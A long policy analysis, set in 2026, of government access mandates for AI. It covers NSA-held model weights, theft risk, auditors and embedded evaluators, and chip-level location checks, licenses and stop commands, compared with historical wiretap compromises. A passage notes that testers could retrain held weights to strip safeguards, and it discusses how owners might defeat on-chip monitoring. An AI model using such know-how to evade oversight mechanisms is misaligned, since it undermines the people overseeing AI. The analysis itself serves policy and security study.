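Warner's public case is mainly about timing. He argues that the worst national security failures often happen when officials recognize a threat but wait for a crisis before acting (Curi, 2026, *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*). His office also says the bill would protect AI from foreign adversaries (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Another agency could serve both aims, but there are good reasons to choose the NSA.

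The NSA already has a center for AI security. ExecutiveGov describes another bill that would require the center to write guidance on protecting model weights, and Trump's order lets the NSA's director decide which models the voluntary program covers. The agency also understands how foreign hackers work and has tested commercial products. If Dickie George's account is right, its testers found security problems in every CALEA switch that manufacturers submitted.

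Secrecy is probably the best argument for keeping a copy of the model on the NSA's own machines. To test whether a model could help someone break into a particular military system, a tester might have to type in classified details of that system. If the model ran on the company's servers, the company could record those details. Having the weights also lets testers retrain the model to remove its safeguards and see what someone who stole it could do with it. That matters under a definition that covers what a model could become after modification.

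The drawback of having the NSA hold the weights is that it also spies, as it did in the Bahamas. NIST does not spy, and the bill already places its risk board there, so Congress could have NIST hold the weights and let NSA staff visit to run classified tests. But NIST would then need the kind of defenses the NSA already has against foreign spies.

### An agency that keeps using the model

Suppose a company delivers a model that is very good at finding software flaws to the NSA in March and releases it in April. In May, NSA hackers use the March copy, with its safeguards removed, to find a way into a foreign phone network. The company would have no record of this, because the model runs on the agency's machines. Russian carriers similarly cannot see what the FSB does with the SORM equipment on their lines.

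It is not clear that using the model in an NSA operation would count as capture. The relevant section's heading refers to testing before release, so operational use goes beyond its apparent purpose. But no clause forbids it, and government lawyers could argue that Congress gave the NSA access without conditions. The FBI made a new legal argument for its collection of call records years after collecting them. A sentence limiting the NSA to testing would make such an argument much harder to defend.

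The bill would also have federal agencies consider whether the Vulnerabilities Equities Process can handle flaws in AI systems. Agencies use this process when they find a flaw in someone's software, to decide whether to tell the maker or keep it secret for their own use. The NSA would have to send companies "relevant guidance", but it could presumably leave out a flaw in a company's model that officials had decided to keep secret.

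Agencies want access to advanced AI models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, that directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". A mandated copy of a model is less useful to an agency that can also buy access to it.

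A state-held copy of a model's weights would mainly weaken the company's ability to set terms. Since February 2026 the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, has been in a legal fight with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, links the dispute to Anthropic's attempt to negotiate its contract for AI services on classified systems. If the department had already held the weights, it would have had less reason to negotiate. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but its example does not depend on who was right about the contract.

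### A second place to steal from

A foreign intelligence service could try to steal a model from the company whether or not the NSA had a copy, and a well-guarded second copy would raise the risk of theft for any one model only slightly. As an invented example, suppose the chance of theft in one year is 10 percent at the company and 2 percent at the NSA, and the two risks are independent. The chance of at least one theft is then 1 − (0.90 × 0.98), or 11.8 percent.

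The NSA would hold many companies' models, however, so a thief who broke into it might get all of them, rather than just the models of one company. The Congressional Research Service raised a similar concern about Trump's voluntary program, warning that sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers.

Protecting model weights from a capable state is very hard. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the research organization RAND, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues identified 38 ways to attack systems that hold them, including bribing staff and tampering with hardware. They concluded that resisting the most capable states would take much more investment over the following years. A mandated copy at the NSA would make it harder to follow two of their recommendations, which were to keep all copies on a few closely monitored systems and to reduce the number of people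 who can reach them.

Model weights are very large files, so limiting how fast data can leave a system makes them harder to steal. In May 2025 Anthropic announced such a limit on the systems that hold its weights. Delivering each new model to the NSA would require an exception to that limit or a courier with a storage drive. The NSA could set a similar limit on its own systems, but the bill would not require it to.

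The NSA is probably better at keeping secrets than most AI companies, but it has failed to protect some important ones. Edward Snowden copied its documents in 2013. In 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools from the agency. In May 2017, attackers used one of them in WannaCry, malicious software that disabled computers around the world, including in British hospitals. The US government blamed North Korea for the attack.

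The Shadow Brokers affair resembles a theft of weights more closely than any wiretap case does, because the NSA lost a tool that others could use. Microsoft had patched the underlying flaw two months before WannaCry, and computers with the patch were safe. No comparable patch exists for stolen weights. Defenders could fix the flaws that a stolen model found, but the model would still work and could look for others.

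The 2026 breach at the FBI is a more recent reason to doubt that agencies can protect what they collect, though it is weaker evidence about the NSA.

A second copy of a model's weights adds little risk if the company is about to publish them, because someone who steals them from the NSA gets them a few weeks early at most. The danger is greatest for models that companies intend to keep on their own servers.

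### Where the comparison with wiretaps fails

A wiretap supplies one person's new calls until the order expires or, if an intruder is using it, until the carrier shuts them out. Someone who steals a copy of a model's weights can keep using it after losing access to the system it came from. They can run it on other computers, train it for new tasks and give it to allies. A stolen list of wiretap targets goes out of date as investigations end. A stolen model also loses value as better ones appear, but it keeps all its original abilities.

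T-Mobile seems to have limited the harm from the Salt Typhoon hacking campaign by noticing the hackers early. Detection could prevent the theft of an AI model's weights only if it came before the thief finished copying them. After that, logs might identify the thief, but nobody could reliably recover the stolen copy.

In other respects a copy of the weights is less dangerous than a wiretap system. It contains no user conversations, except any that the company used in training and the model memorized, so the NSA could not use it to find out what a politician or a journalist had asked a chatbot. The NSA could use the model to analyze calls and messages it had collected in other ways, but the bill would not give it more of them. Delivering a copy also need not leave a permanent channel into the company's network, so the fear that mandated access makes the network easier to enter is only a weak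 objection here.

### Designs that hand over less, and one that hands over more

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would give the government even more access than Warner's. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to give the Energy Department whatever it needed for a testing program, which could include the weights, code and training data. Nobody could deploy such a model without complying, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

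The duty would apply from the start of a training run, so the department could ask for an unfinished model. If its tests didn't need the weights, it could ask for less. The Energy Department has less use for a hacking tool than the NSA does, which makes domestic capture less likely. But this bill also lacks rules on storage and deletion. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the department would not have to destroy the weights it had collected.

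Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, lets companies voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order does not mention weights, so a company could offer to let officials query the model on the company's servers. The order bars the use of these provisions to create a mandatory license.

The detailed terms, which the administration reportedly finished in early August, remain secret. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (ARI, 2026), from organizations led by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, urged Trump to release them. Democrats were still pressing the White House in October, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026). A week later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said it was unclear which models the terms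 covered or whether they stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Outsiders cannot tell whether any company is handing over weights, or whether the terms include the protections promised in the order.

Companies may not feel free to refuse, even though they formally can. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public use. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. In July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, where Conner works, concludes that the program is voluntary "in name only". These events are good evidence that the government can influence when companies release models, but they don't show that a company has had to surrender a model's weights.

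The White House accord of September 2026 would involve the government less directly. Six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, signed it and made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, but have set no date by which the auditors must finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Each company chooses and pays its own auditor. An auditor could work on the company's premises, so the accord does not require another copy of the model weights.

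This arrangement is weak because a company can decide how much to show. In September, ARI (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders that voluntary transparency reaches only as far as companies allow, and asked for mandatory, independent audits. A House bill, *The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would partly meet that request by requiring independent audits of large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill also treats the theft of weights as a critical safety incident. It appears to exclude "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from the risks it covers, so it would do little about an agency that found a lawful way to use a model for its own operations.

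Evaluators can also work inside a company. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic keeps the model weights, and METR publishes its reports. Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require narrow redactions. The next month, OpenAI described agreements with METR and three other organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organizations to delay publication.

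In November METR published its first results, an assessment of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to take METR's word for part of the argument. The arrangement still did not prevent METR from contradicting the company, since METR wrote that Anthropic's own risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

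Embedded evaluators also bring some risk of capture. A foreign service could recruit one of them, as it could an employee, though six more people add little to that risk at a company of Anthropic's size. Evaluators might also become too friendly with the people they check. Phone company employees who shared an office with FBI agents stopped questioning the agents' requests. METR's staff work in the office of Anthropic, the company they evaluate, so similar friendliness would make them less critical of it.

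| Design | What leaves the company | Who holds the weights | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure AI Act | Probably the weights and the software to run them | Company and NSA | No company that wants to release the model |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Weights, code and training data, if requested | Company and Energy Department | No covered developer |
| Executive Order 14409 | Access to the model; terms secret | Company; possibly agencies too | The company, on paper |
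| White House accord | The auditor's findings | Company | The company, since the accord is voluntary |
| METR at Anthropic | Reports, after redactions | Anthropic | Anthropic can redact but not veto |

Congress could require companies to let the NSA test their models without requiring them to hand over the weights. NSA testers could work in a locked room at the company's data center, where the weights would stay, on machines the company does not monitor. This would protect most classified questions, although the NSA would have to trust hardware the company had installed. If the NSA insisted on its own copy, the law could restrict that copy to testing and set a date for deleting it. Features in AI chips might help enforce these limits. Otherwise an outside inspector would have to check, because the company could not tell whether the NSA had erased every copy.

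## Access built into AI chips

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let the government decrypt them. The plan would have built the state's access into the chip rather than the carrier's network, and some people now propose doing the same with AI chips. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, cites Clipper as a reason to keep such access out of its products.

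### The Clipper chip and its two key holders

The NSA designed Clipper's encryption method and kept it secret. Each chip had a serial number and a permanent 80-bit key. The government planned to split every key K into two parts, K₁ and K₂, so that K = K₁ ⊕ K₂, where ⊕ means comparing two numbers bit by bit and writing a 1 wherever they differ. K₁ was random, so neither part alone revealed anything about K. NIST, the standards agency, would keep one part and the Treasury Department the other.

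A tap on a Clipper phone would have worked like this:

1. The phones agreed on a temporary key for the call. Along with the encrypted speech, the chip sent its serial number and a copy of the temporary key, locked with its permanent key.
2. Police who had tapped the line read the serial number with special equipment and sent it to both agencies, certifying that they had legal authority.
3. Each agency released its part. The police combined the two, unlocked the temporary key and listened.

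The combined key would open every call that phone made, including calls outside the dates of the order. The rules required the police to stop decrypting calls when the order expired, but the encryption did not prevent them from continuing. Splitting each key between two agencies protected the keys against one corrupt official or a break-in at one agency. It protected them much less against the government itself, because both agencies belonged to the executive branch and a president could have tried to order both to cooperate.

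In 1994 Matt Blaze, then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw that let users keep Clipper's encryption while defeating the government's access.

Clipper failed mainly because people didn't have to buy it. Other encryption products came without a spare key for the government, and some were free. Outside experts could not freely examine Clipper's secret algorithm, and foreign customers had little reason to want a phone whose calls the US government could decrypt. In a 1994 Time/CNN poll, 80 percent of Americans opposed the chip after hearing what it did. The government bought several thousand of AT&T's Clipper phones to start a market, but few private buyers followed, and the plan had failed by 1996.

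No one has reported a theft of the keys, but so few phones were in use that this is weak evidence that the agencies could have protected the keys to a popular product. The flaw Blaze found helped users evade the access but did not let outsiders take it over. Clipper is therefore good evidence that customers avoid such products when they have a choice, but poor evidence about the risk of outsiders capturing the access.

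### What the chip does when someone contacts it

The hardware-enabled mechanisms proposed for AI chips differ greatly in what they would let an outsider do. One might only let the outsider check a chip's location, while others might let the outsider monitor the work the chip is doing or control it with commands.

All of these designs rely on digital signatures. A signer uses a private key to produce signatures, and anyone can check them with the matching public key. A chip can sign its answers with a private key stored inside it, and the manufacturer signs a certificate confirming that the key belongs to a genuine chip. The outside authority signs its commands, and the chip checks the signature before executing them.

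| | Who signs | What a thief with the signing key could do | What a government could make the operator do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | The chip; the manufacturer certifies its key | Make a smuggled chip appear to be in a permitted place | Hand over the locations of customers' chips |
| Workload report | The chip; the manufacturer certifies its key | Hide a training run or invent one | Hand over reports on customers' computing |
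| License to run | The licensing authority | Run chips that have no valid license | Stop chips by refusing to renew |
| Stop command | Whoever may send the command | Stop other people's chips | Stop other people's chips |

#### Location checks

The simplest location check measures how long a chip takes to reply. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Light travels about 186 miles in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, the chip can be at most 93 × *t* miles away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds is less than 375 miles from it, so the chip cannot be on the Chinese mainland, which is more than 1,000 miles from Singapore.

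Slow equipment or an indirect route makes a chip look farther away than it is, never nearer, so the location estimate is rough. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is too imprecise to identify a building but precise enough to identify most countries.

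The check fails if someone extracts the chip's private key, because another machine could then answer in its place. A thief who obtained the manufacturer's certificate key could do more damage by certifying keys for chips that don't exist. Either theft would probably benefit a smuggler, who could hide where chips had gone but would gain no power over anyone else's computer.

An intruder in the database of answers would learn who has advanced chips and roughly where they are. This would be the closest equivalent to a stolen list of wiretap targets, though probably much less valuable, because large data centers are visible from space and many of their owners advertise them. The theft would matter most to an owner trying to hide its chips, such as a military that had spread them among ordinary commercial buildings.

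#### Workload reports

A chip could also report how much computation it has done, or which other chips it is connected to. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that such reports could also cover the data and training techniques a developer used. They think such hardware might let outside auditors evaluate a model without direct access to its weights. If that worked, the NSA could test a model while the company kept the only copy.

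Workload reports would interest spies more than locations would. Even a total count of computing operations could reveal when a company had started training a much larger model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes an on-chip version that goes further, with chips logging traces of their activity for confidential analysis. Anyone who could read those traces might learn a good deal about how a rival builds its models.

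The damage from a breach would depend less on the signing key, which protects against false reports, than on who could decrypt the reports and where the results were stored. An intruder would find little worth stealing if the inspector received only a yes or no on whether a training run had exceeded a limit. If the inspector received the traces themselves, an intruder could steal many companies' secrets at once from the inspector's office.

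#### Licenses and stop commands

O'Gara and colleagues also describe "offline licensing", in which a chip works only while it holds a valid license. The license could cover a fixed period or a fixed amount of computation, after which the owner would need another. The embedded off-switch proposed in 2025 is a robust version of offline licensing because each of its security blocks would check the license separately.

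Under a licensing scheme, a foreign thief who copied the key could defeat export controls by issuing licenses to smuggled chips, but could not stop anyone else's chips, because the rightful authority would keep renewing their licenses. A government that controlled the authority could refuse to renew the licenses of a company that had displeased it, and so shut the company down. Losing the key altogether would also be dangerous, since chips would stop working as their licenses ran out.

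A stop command is more dangerous because anyone who stole the key could use it. An enemy could turn off the chips that a country's banks or military planners rely on whenever it chose. A promise never to use the command would not remove the risk, as the dormant wiretap function in Athens showed.

#### The key for software updates

A location check can't stop a chip, but a change to the chip's internal software might make that possible. Modern chips typically accept new internal software only if it is signed with the manufacturer's key. Anyone with that key could try to add functions to the chip, within the limits of the hardware and only if the owner accepts the update. This is probably the most valuable key in the whole system. The manufacturer already holds it without any mandate, and a law on location checks would not remove it.

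Companies sometimes lose signing keys. In 2022 hackers stole data from Nvidia, including two certificates for signing ordinary PC software, and criminals used them to make malware look like Nvidia software. In 2023 Chinese hackers used a Microsoft signing key to read the email of US officials, including Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, whose department enforces the export controls on chips. A government review board found the following year that Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key. None of these keys controlled AI chips, and companies may guard the keys for internal chip software more carefully. But the Microsoft case is close to what critics of chip access fear, because a foreign state used one company's key against many of its customers.

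### The Chip Security Act

US law restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers get around it by shipping chips through other countries. The *Chip Security Act* (2025), a bill in Congress, would require the Commerce Department to set standards for mechanisms that detect this smuggling. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the Senate and House versions in May 2025.

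As introduced, the bill gave the department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the other main duty would fall on companies with export licenses, which would have to report any chip that had been diverted, tampered with or found somewhere other than where the license allowed. This information would thus pass through the company, which could hardly refuse to report it.

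The 2025 text also provided for stronger "secondary" requirements later. Before setting them, officials would study options that included checking workloads and modifying how illegally acquired chips function. Modifying a chip remotely would require a command. The bill itself would not have required chips to accept one, but the secondary requirements could have.

The version now close to passage looks milder. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report, a company could comply through inspections of its customers' facilities, written attestations, or signals from the chips. Only the signals involve an access point. Inspectors can be bribed or deceived, but inspections don't give anyone a way to take over a data center.

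The bill has had little opposition in Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0, according to Legis1. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that it would be part of an amendment to the Senate's annual defense bill. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add it and two other chip bills to the final defense package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker who needed to agree to the plan. As of December 5, the act is not law, but Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

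Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". Location checks are already accurate enough to do that. They are much less useful for recovering a smuggled chip, and if a chip never responds, the check shows only that it is missing. This design is the safest if someone else takes control of it, but it also does the least to stop smugglers, so lawmakers may come to want more.

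Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, published in 2025, reported that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who co-sponsored the act, planned a bill that would both track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. In November 2026 he said he would introduce legislation in the new year requiring a license to operate an advanced chip. The system would verify the license before the chip could connect, so whoever controlled the licensing could stop chips from running.

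### Nvidia, China and the argument over backdoors

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a backdoor. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market, reducing its performance to satisfy American export rules. The regulator pointed to calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that the H20 had any backdoor, and China published no technical evidence of one.

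China wants Chinese companies to make AI chips, so it has its own reason to discourage purchases of American ones. Even so, the regulator's questions were predictable, because a buyer in Beijing cannot easily prove that a chip has no hidden function, and American politicians were publicly asking for roughly that kind of function. The proposal alone damaged trust in a chip that, as far as anyone has shown, had no access point. A revised draft by the U.S. Congress from July 2025 opens by declaring that American technology should be the foundation of AI worldwide, which depends on foreign customers being willing to buy it.

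Five days after the summons, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a statement that its chips do not and should not have kill switches or backdoors. He argued that a permanent hardware flaw outside the owner's control would be a gift to hackers and hostile states. He cited Clipper as proof, saying that researchers had found flaws in it and that government access had undermined users' confidence.

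The point about confidence is right. Clipper's flaws support Nvidia's argument less well, because the best-known one weakened the government's access and did not give access to others. Clipper also exposed the content of calls, which a location check does not. The comparison best fits a command that stops chips or a license they need to run, because one organization's key would affect every chip sold.

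The act's supporters reply that a location check needs no remote control. They say that the owner would run the software and that the check could use the secure channels through which Nvidia's chips already prove their identity. They add that it would work separately from the customer's computing and could not turn a chip off. They also quote Reber, who rejected comparisons with the "find my phone" feature because "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". A location check delivered as a software update would seem to be the kind of feature Reber accepts.

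The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that mandatory location verification could compromise the systems that depend on the chips. Any added software can have bugs, and a 180-day deadline would encourage haste. The risk depends on the design. An attacker would gain very little from a program that only signs a random number, but a lot from a management tool with wide access to the owner's servers.

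The supporters have the better argument about function but are less convincing about what follows. O'Gara and colleagues, who favor research on these mechanisms, suggest that reliable location reports could help with "deactivating" chips that turn up in countries under export controls. Foster's bills move in the same direction. A later law requiring chips to have a license to run would change what an intruder or a government could do with the system, though it would not be capture, just as the FCC's extension of CALEA was not.

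Another dispute is over whether the checks are technically possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment, so Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, is the only source for the quotation.

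Nvidia's later conduct supports him. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers. On November 30, 2026, it said it would require non-US "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI chips, to use the tool (Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia has not given a start date.

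A tool that customers must run is hard to describe as controlled by the user, although the requirement does not strictly contradict Reber's statement, because Fleet Intelligence is software. Faisal adds that the tool can track processors for US government audits. Nvidia will therefore collect location data from these customers whether or not Congress acts, so the mandate would add little risk for them. It would add more risk for other buyers, and it would stop Nvidia from dropping the tool if the tool proved insecure.

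### How secure the features would be

Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts to study how states could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. They considered only projects using thousands of chips for several months. They conclude that people will probably be able to get around both checks built into chips and separate monitoring devices until research progresses substantially. Insecure chips might need to be replaced.

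Many chips already have some of the necessary parts, such as secure boot, which checks their software at startup, and confidential computing, which shields data from the machine's operator. Companies added these features to protect customers from hackers. Verifying an agreement between states is harder, because the chip's owner may be the attacker. The owner can keep the chip in a private building for years and may have a government's laboratories to work on it. O'Gara and colleagues therefore put resistance to physical tampering first among the problems they want researchers to solve.

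This finding is more a reason to doubt the mechanisms' usefulness than to fear their capture. If a smuggler can defeat a chip's location check, the check has failed to enforce the export rules, but no third party has gained control of anything. An honest owner should worry about outsiders gaining access that the owner can't block. Making a feature impossible for the owner to disable protects well against smugglers, but it would leave the owner helpless if someone else took control of the feature.

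Monitoring devices outside the chip avoid some of this conflict. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, which would copy the data passing between chips and compare it with what the owner claims to be running, and sensors that would measure quantities such as power use. Either device could be added to existing machines and inspected by both sides. A network tap is almost literally a wiretap, and an intruder who controlled one might see valuable data. A power meter would reveal far less, but inferring the chips' activity from its readings is still an unsolved problem.

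### Open designs and shared control

Baker and colleagues want the security features to use open-source designs that many experts have examined. Publishing the design would avoid the secrecy that hurt Clipper, but a buyer would still have to trust that the factory had built what was published. They therefore call for methods of scanning a finished chip and comparing its layout with the design. With such a method, a Chinese customer could check for a hidden stop command instead of relying on Nvidia's denial. No such method yet works at this scale.

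They also advise caution about any mechanism that both monitors and enforces, and suggest requiring several parties to approve an enforcement action. Cryptography can do this by dividing a signing key so that signing requires, for example, any three of five holders. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each holder has a 5 percent chance of having its share stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent. The chance of a thief obtaining enough shares to sign would be 5 percent with a single holder, 0.25 percent (0.05²) for a Clipper-style key with two holders, and about 0.12 percent for a three-of-five key. If all five holders stored their shares on the same model of equipment, the thefts would not be independent, because one flaw could expose every share.

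Sharing a key between governments is still only a concept, but it would also give protection that Clipper lacked, because no president or prime minister could order all the holders to comply. The effect depends on how many holders must agree. If chips need every government's consent to keep running, any one of them can shut the chips down, so adding governments makes a shutdown more likely. Requiring unanimous agreement to stop the chips would instead let any one government block a shutdown, even a justified one. Under a three-of-five rule, no single government could force or block a shutdown, although three could still act together against the other two.

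*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six approaches, three of which need no device on or near a chip: protecting whistleblowers, interviewing staff and using ordinary intelligence work. Baker and colleagues consider these three the most readily available because they require no new technology, but cannot say how well they would work against a state whose employees were loyal or afraid.

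## What the cases share and how far they apply to AI

Governments have barely begun to build access into AI systems, so there are no known cases of unintended users capturing it. The prediction that this will happen rests mostly on cases from telephone networks. The table sorts those cases by who was meant to use the access, who actually used it, whether they needed a mandate to get what they obtained, and what failed.

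| Case | Intended user | Actual user | Possible without a mandate? | Safeguard missing or failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vodafone Greece, 2004–05 | None yet; the function was dormant | Intruders, probably American | Yes, with more work; no Greek mandate was in force | Software checks, long-term logs |
| Bahamas, to 2014 | Local police, helping the DEA | NSA | Probably; the NSA used other cover elsewhere | Local engineers to inspect the equipment |
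| FBI exigent letters, 2003–06 | FBI, with legal process | FBI, without it | Yes; these were ordinary call records | A gatekeeper willing to refuse |
| Telecom Italia, to 2006 | Staff, for company business | Security staff, for illegal files | Probably yes | Supervision of the security department |
| Russia's SORM | Agencies with a judge's approval | Agencies, sometimes before approval | Not without the carrier's knowledge | Gatekeeper, logs, careful judges |
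| Salt Typhoon, to 2024 | US agencies, through carriers | Chinese state hackers | Call records, yes; court-order material, partly | Software updates, strong logins, monitoring |
| FBI network, 2026 | FBI | Hackers; press sources suspect China | Yes; pen registers are older than CALEA | Unclear; entry was through a supplier |

Mandates made the clearest difference in Russia and in part of the Salt Typhoon theft, so critics who cite all seven cases as evidence against capability mandates are counting too many.

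### What recurs

Poor logging is the most common failure. Vodafone kept its transaction logs for five days, Russia's rules prohibited logs of targets, and many of Salt Typhoon's victims recorded too little. Poor logging helps intruders stay in a system, though it isn't how they get in. Even good records need to be reviewed by someone independent. The FBI's own lawyers learned of the exigent letters in 2004, but the practice continued until an inspector general reported on it three years later.

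Russia has no gatekeeper, and gatekeepers in the other cases failed in different ways. The phone companies' employees at the FBI stopped checking requests, and Telecom Italia's head of security ran the scheme himself. The intruders in Athens and in the Salt Typhoon hacks bypassed the gatekeeper. Even a diligent gatekeeper can refuse only people who ask for access, so having one protects mainly against domestic capture.

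The cases also share the gathering of valuable data in one place. Lists of surveillance targets drew hackers to the carriers, apparently to Google in 2009–10, and perhaps to the FBI.

Discovery was usually slow and often accidental. A botched software update exposed the Athens operation after seven months. Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the Bahamian recordings, and a curious programmer found the leaking Russian devices. Early reports in Nextgov suggested that Salt Typhoon may have spent months inside systems that handle wiretap requests. By contrast, T-Mobile's security staff and Telecom Italia's auditors found problems because it was their job to look. Slow discovery may seem more typical than it is, since a carrier that expels an intruder on the first day rarely makes the news.

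### What the cases can show without a failure rate

People know about these cases because something went wrong. When an intercept system runs for twenty years without an intruder, journalists have nothing to report, and nobody publishes a count of such systems. Dividing the known captures by a guess at the number of systems would not give a reliable failure rate, because it would leave out unnoticed captures.

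The CALEA switches that the NSA reportedly tested are the closest thing to an unselected sample, since none was chosen because of a break-in. But the result is a count of flaws, not captures, and it rests on one former official's account.

Even a reliable capture rate would not measure the harm that mandates cause, because some intruders were already in the network before they reached the wiretap systems, as Salt Typhoon was at two American carriers. An assessment of a proposed mandate should estimate the extra harm that the access point makes possible.

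A single case of unauthorized use is enough to refute the promise that only authorized people will ever use an access point, and there are several such cases, so this conclusion doesn't depend on how often such use occurs. The NSA's slides on foreign intercept systems also show that at least one major intelligence service set out to exploit them, so designers should plan for a patient and well-funded opponent.

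Matt Blaze went further in testimony that Schneier reproduces. He told Congress that something like Salt Typhoon "was inevitable, and will likely happen again" without significant changes. This claim is too strong for any one carrier but reasonable for the whole industry, because the hackers could concentrate on careless companies. They reached at least two wiretap systems within about thirty years of CALEA's passage.

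How low the risk must be for the access to be worth having depends on how much harm its misuse could do. If someone captured a location check on AI chips, the harm would probably be small, so a fairly high risk might be tolerable. For a command that could stop most of a country's AI chips, the risk would have to be tiny. The telephone cases provide no evidence that an ordinary company could guarantee a risk that low.

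### How small risks add up

Suppose, for illustration, that each site with an access point has a 2 percent chance of being compromised in any year. Over ten years, the chance that a given site is compromised at least once is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. Five independent sites over the same period amount to fifty site-years, so the chance that at least one of them is compromised is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. A government that requires five companies to build such access should therefore expect at least one compromise, even though each company may consider its own risk acceptable.

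The calculation changes if all five sites use the same vendor's equipment. In the extreme case, the 2 percent is the yearly chance that someone finds a flaw in that equipment and uses it at all five sites. The chance of at least one compromise over ten years falls to 18 percent, but the chance that all five are compromised rises from about 0.02 percent (0.18⁵) to 18 percent. The average number of sites compromised is 0.9 either way.

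Telephone networks fall between these extremes. Reason (2024) cites security researcher Nicholas Weaver's point that any phone switch sold in the United States must include a wiretap function, so a few manufacturers' designs end up in many networks. Some carriers also use the same intermediary companies to handle wiretap orders. When news of Salt Typhoon broke, Schneier on Security's *China Possibly Hacking US "Lawful Access" Backdoor* guessed from the wording of a newspaper report that the hackers had attacked one of these intermediaries. Officials later described hackers moving through the carriers' own networks, but one break-in at an intermediary could still expose several carriers' wiretaps.

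AI chips are closer to the extreme case, because Nvidia makes so many of them. A flaw in a mandated feature could affect every chip of the same design. But a single large vendor can afford better security than five small ones, which would lower the 2 percent.

### Where AI differs from telephones

Attackers who took over built-in access to a chatbot could expose private conversations, much as they could by taking over a wiretap. A thief who copies model weights can keep using the model after the break-in ends. Leaks from chip monitoring could do harm with no telephone equivalent. O'Gara and colleagues warn that developers might learn of competitors' breakthroughs from leaked data and use them to advance faster. That would undermine one aim of monitoring, which is to let governments slow AI development.

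How often the state uses its access also matters, because frequent use favors automatic systems that are always on. Police use wiretaps year-round, whereas Senator Warner's bill would require access only when a company was about to release an advanced model. Someone could deliver each model by hand, and nothing would have to stay connected between deliveries. Location checks need an automatic system, since only software can repeatedly check more than 100,000 chips. A government might never use a stop command, but every chip would have to stay ready to receive one.

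Far fewer companies hold the most advanced models than run telephone networks. A few sites are easier to defend and inspect than many, but each break-in does more damage. Some safety proposals would increase this concentration. *The Closing Window* (2026), which argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, suggests limiting direct chip sales to small buyers and having them rent computing power instead. The chips would stay in a few large data centers that governments could track.

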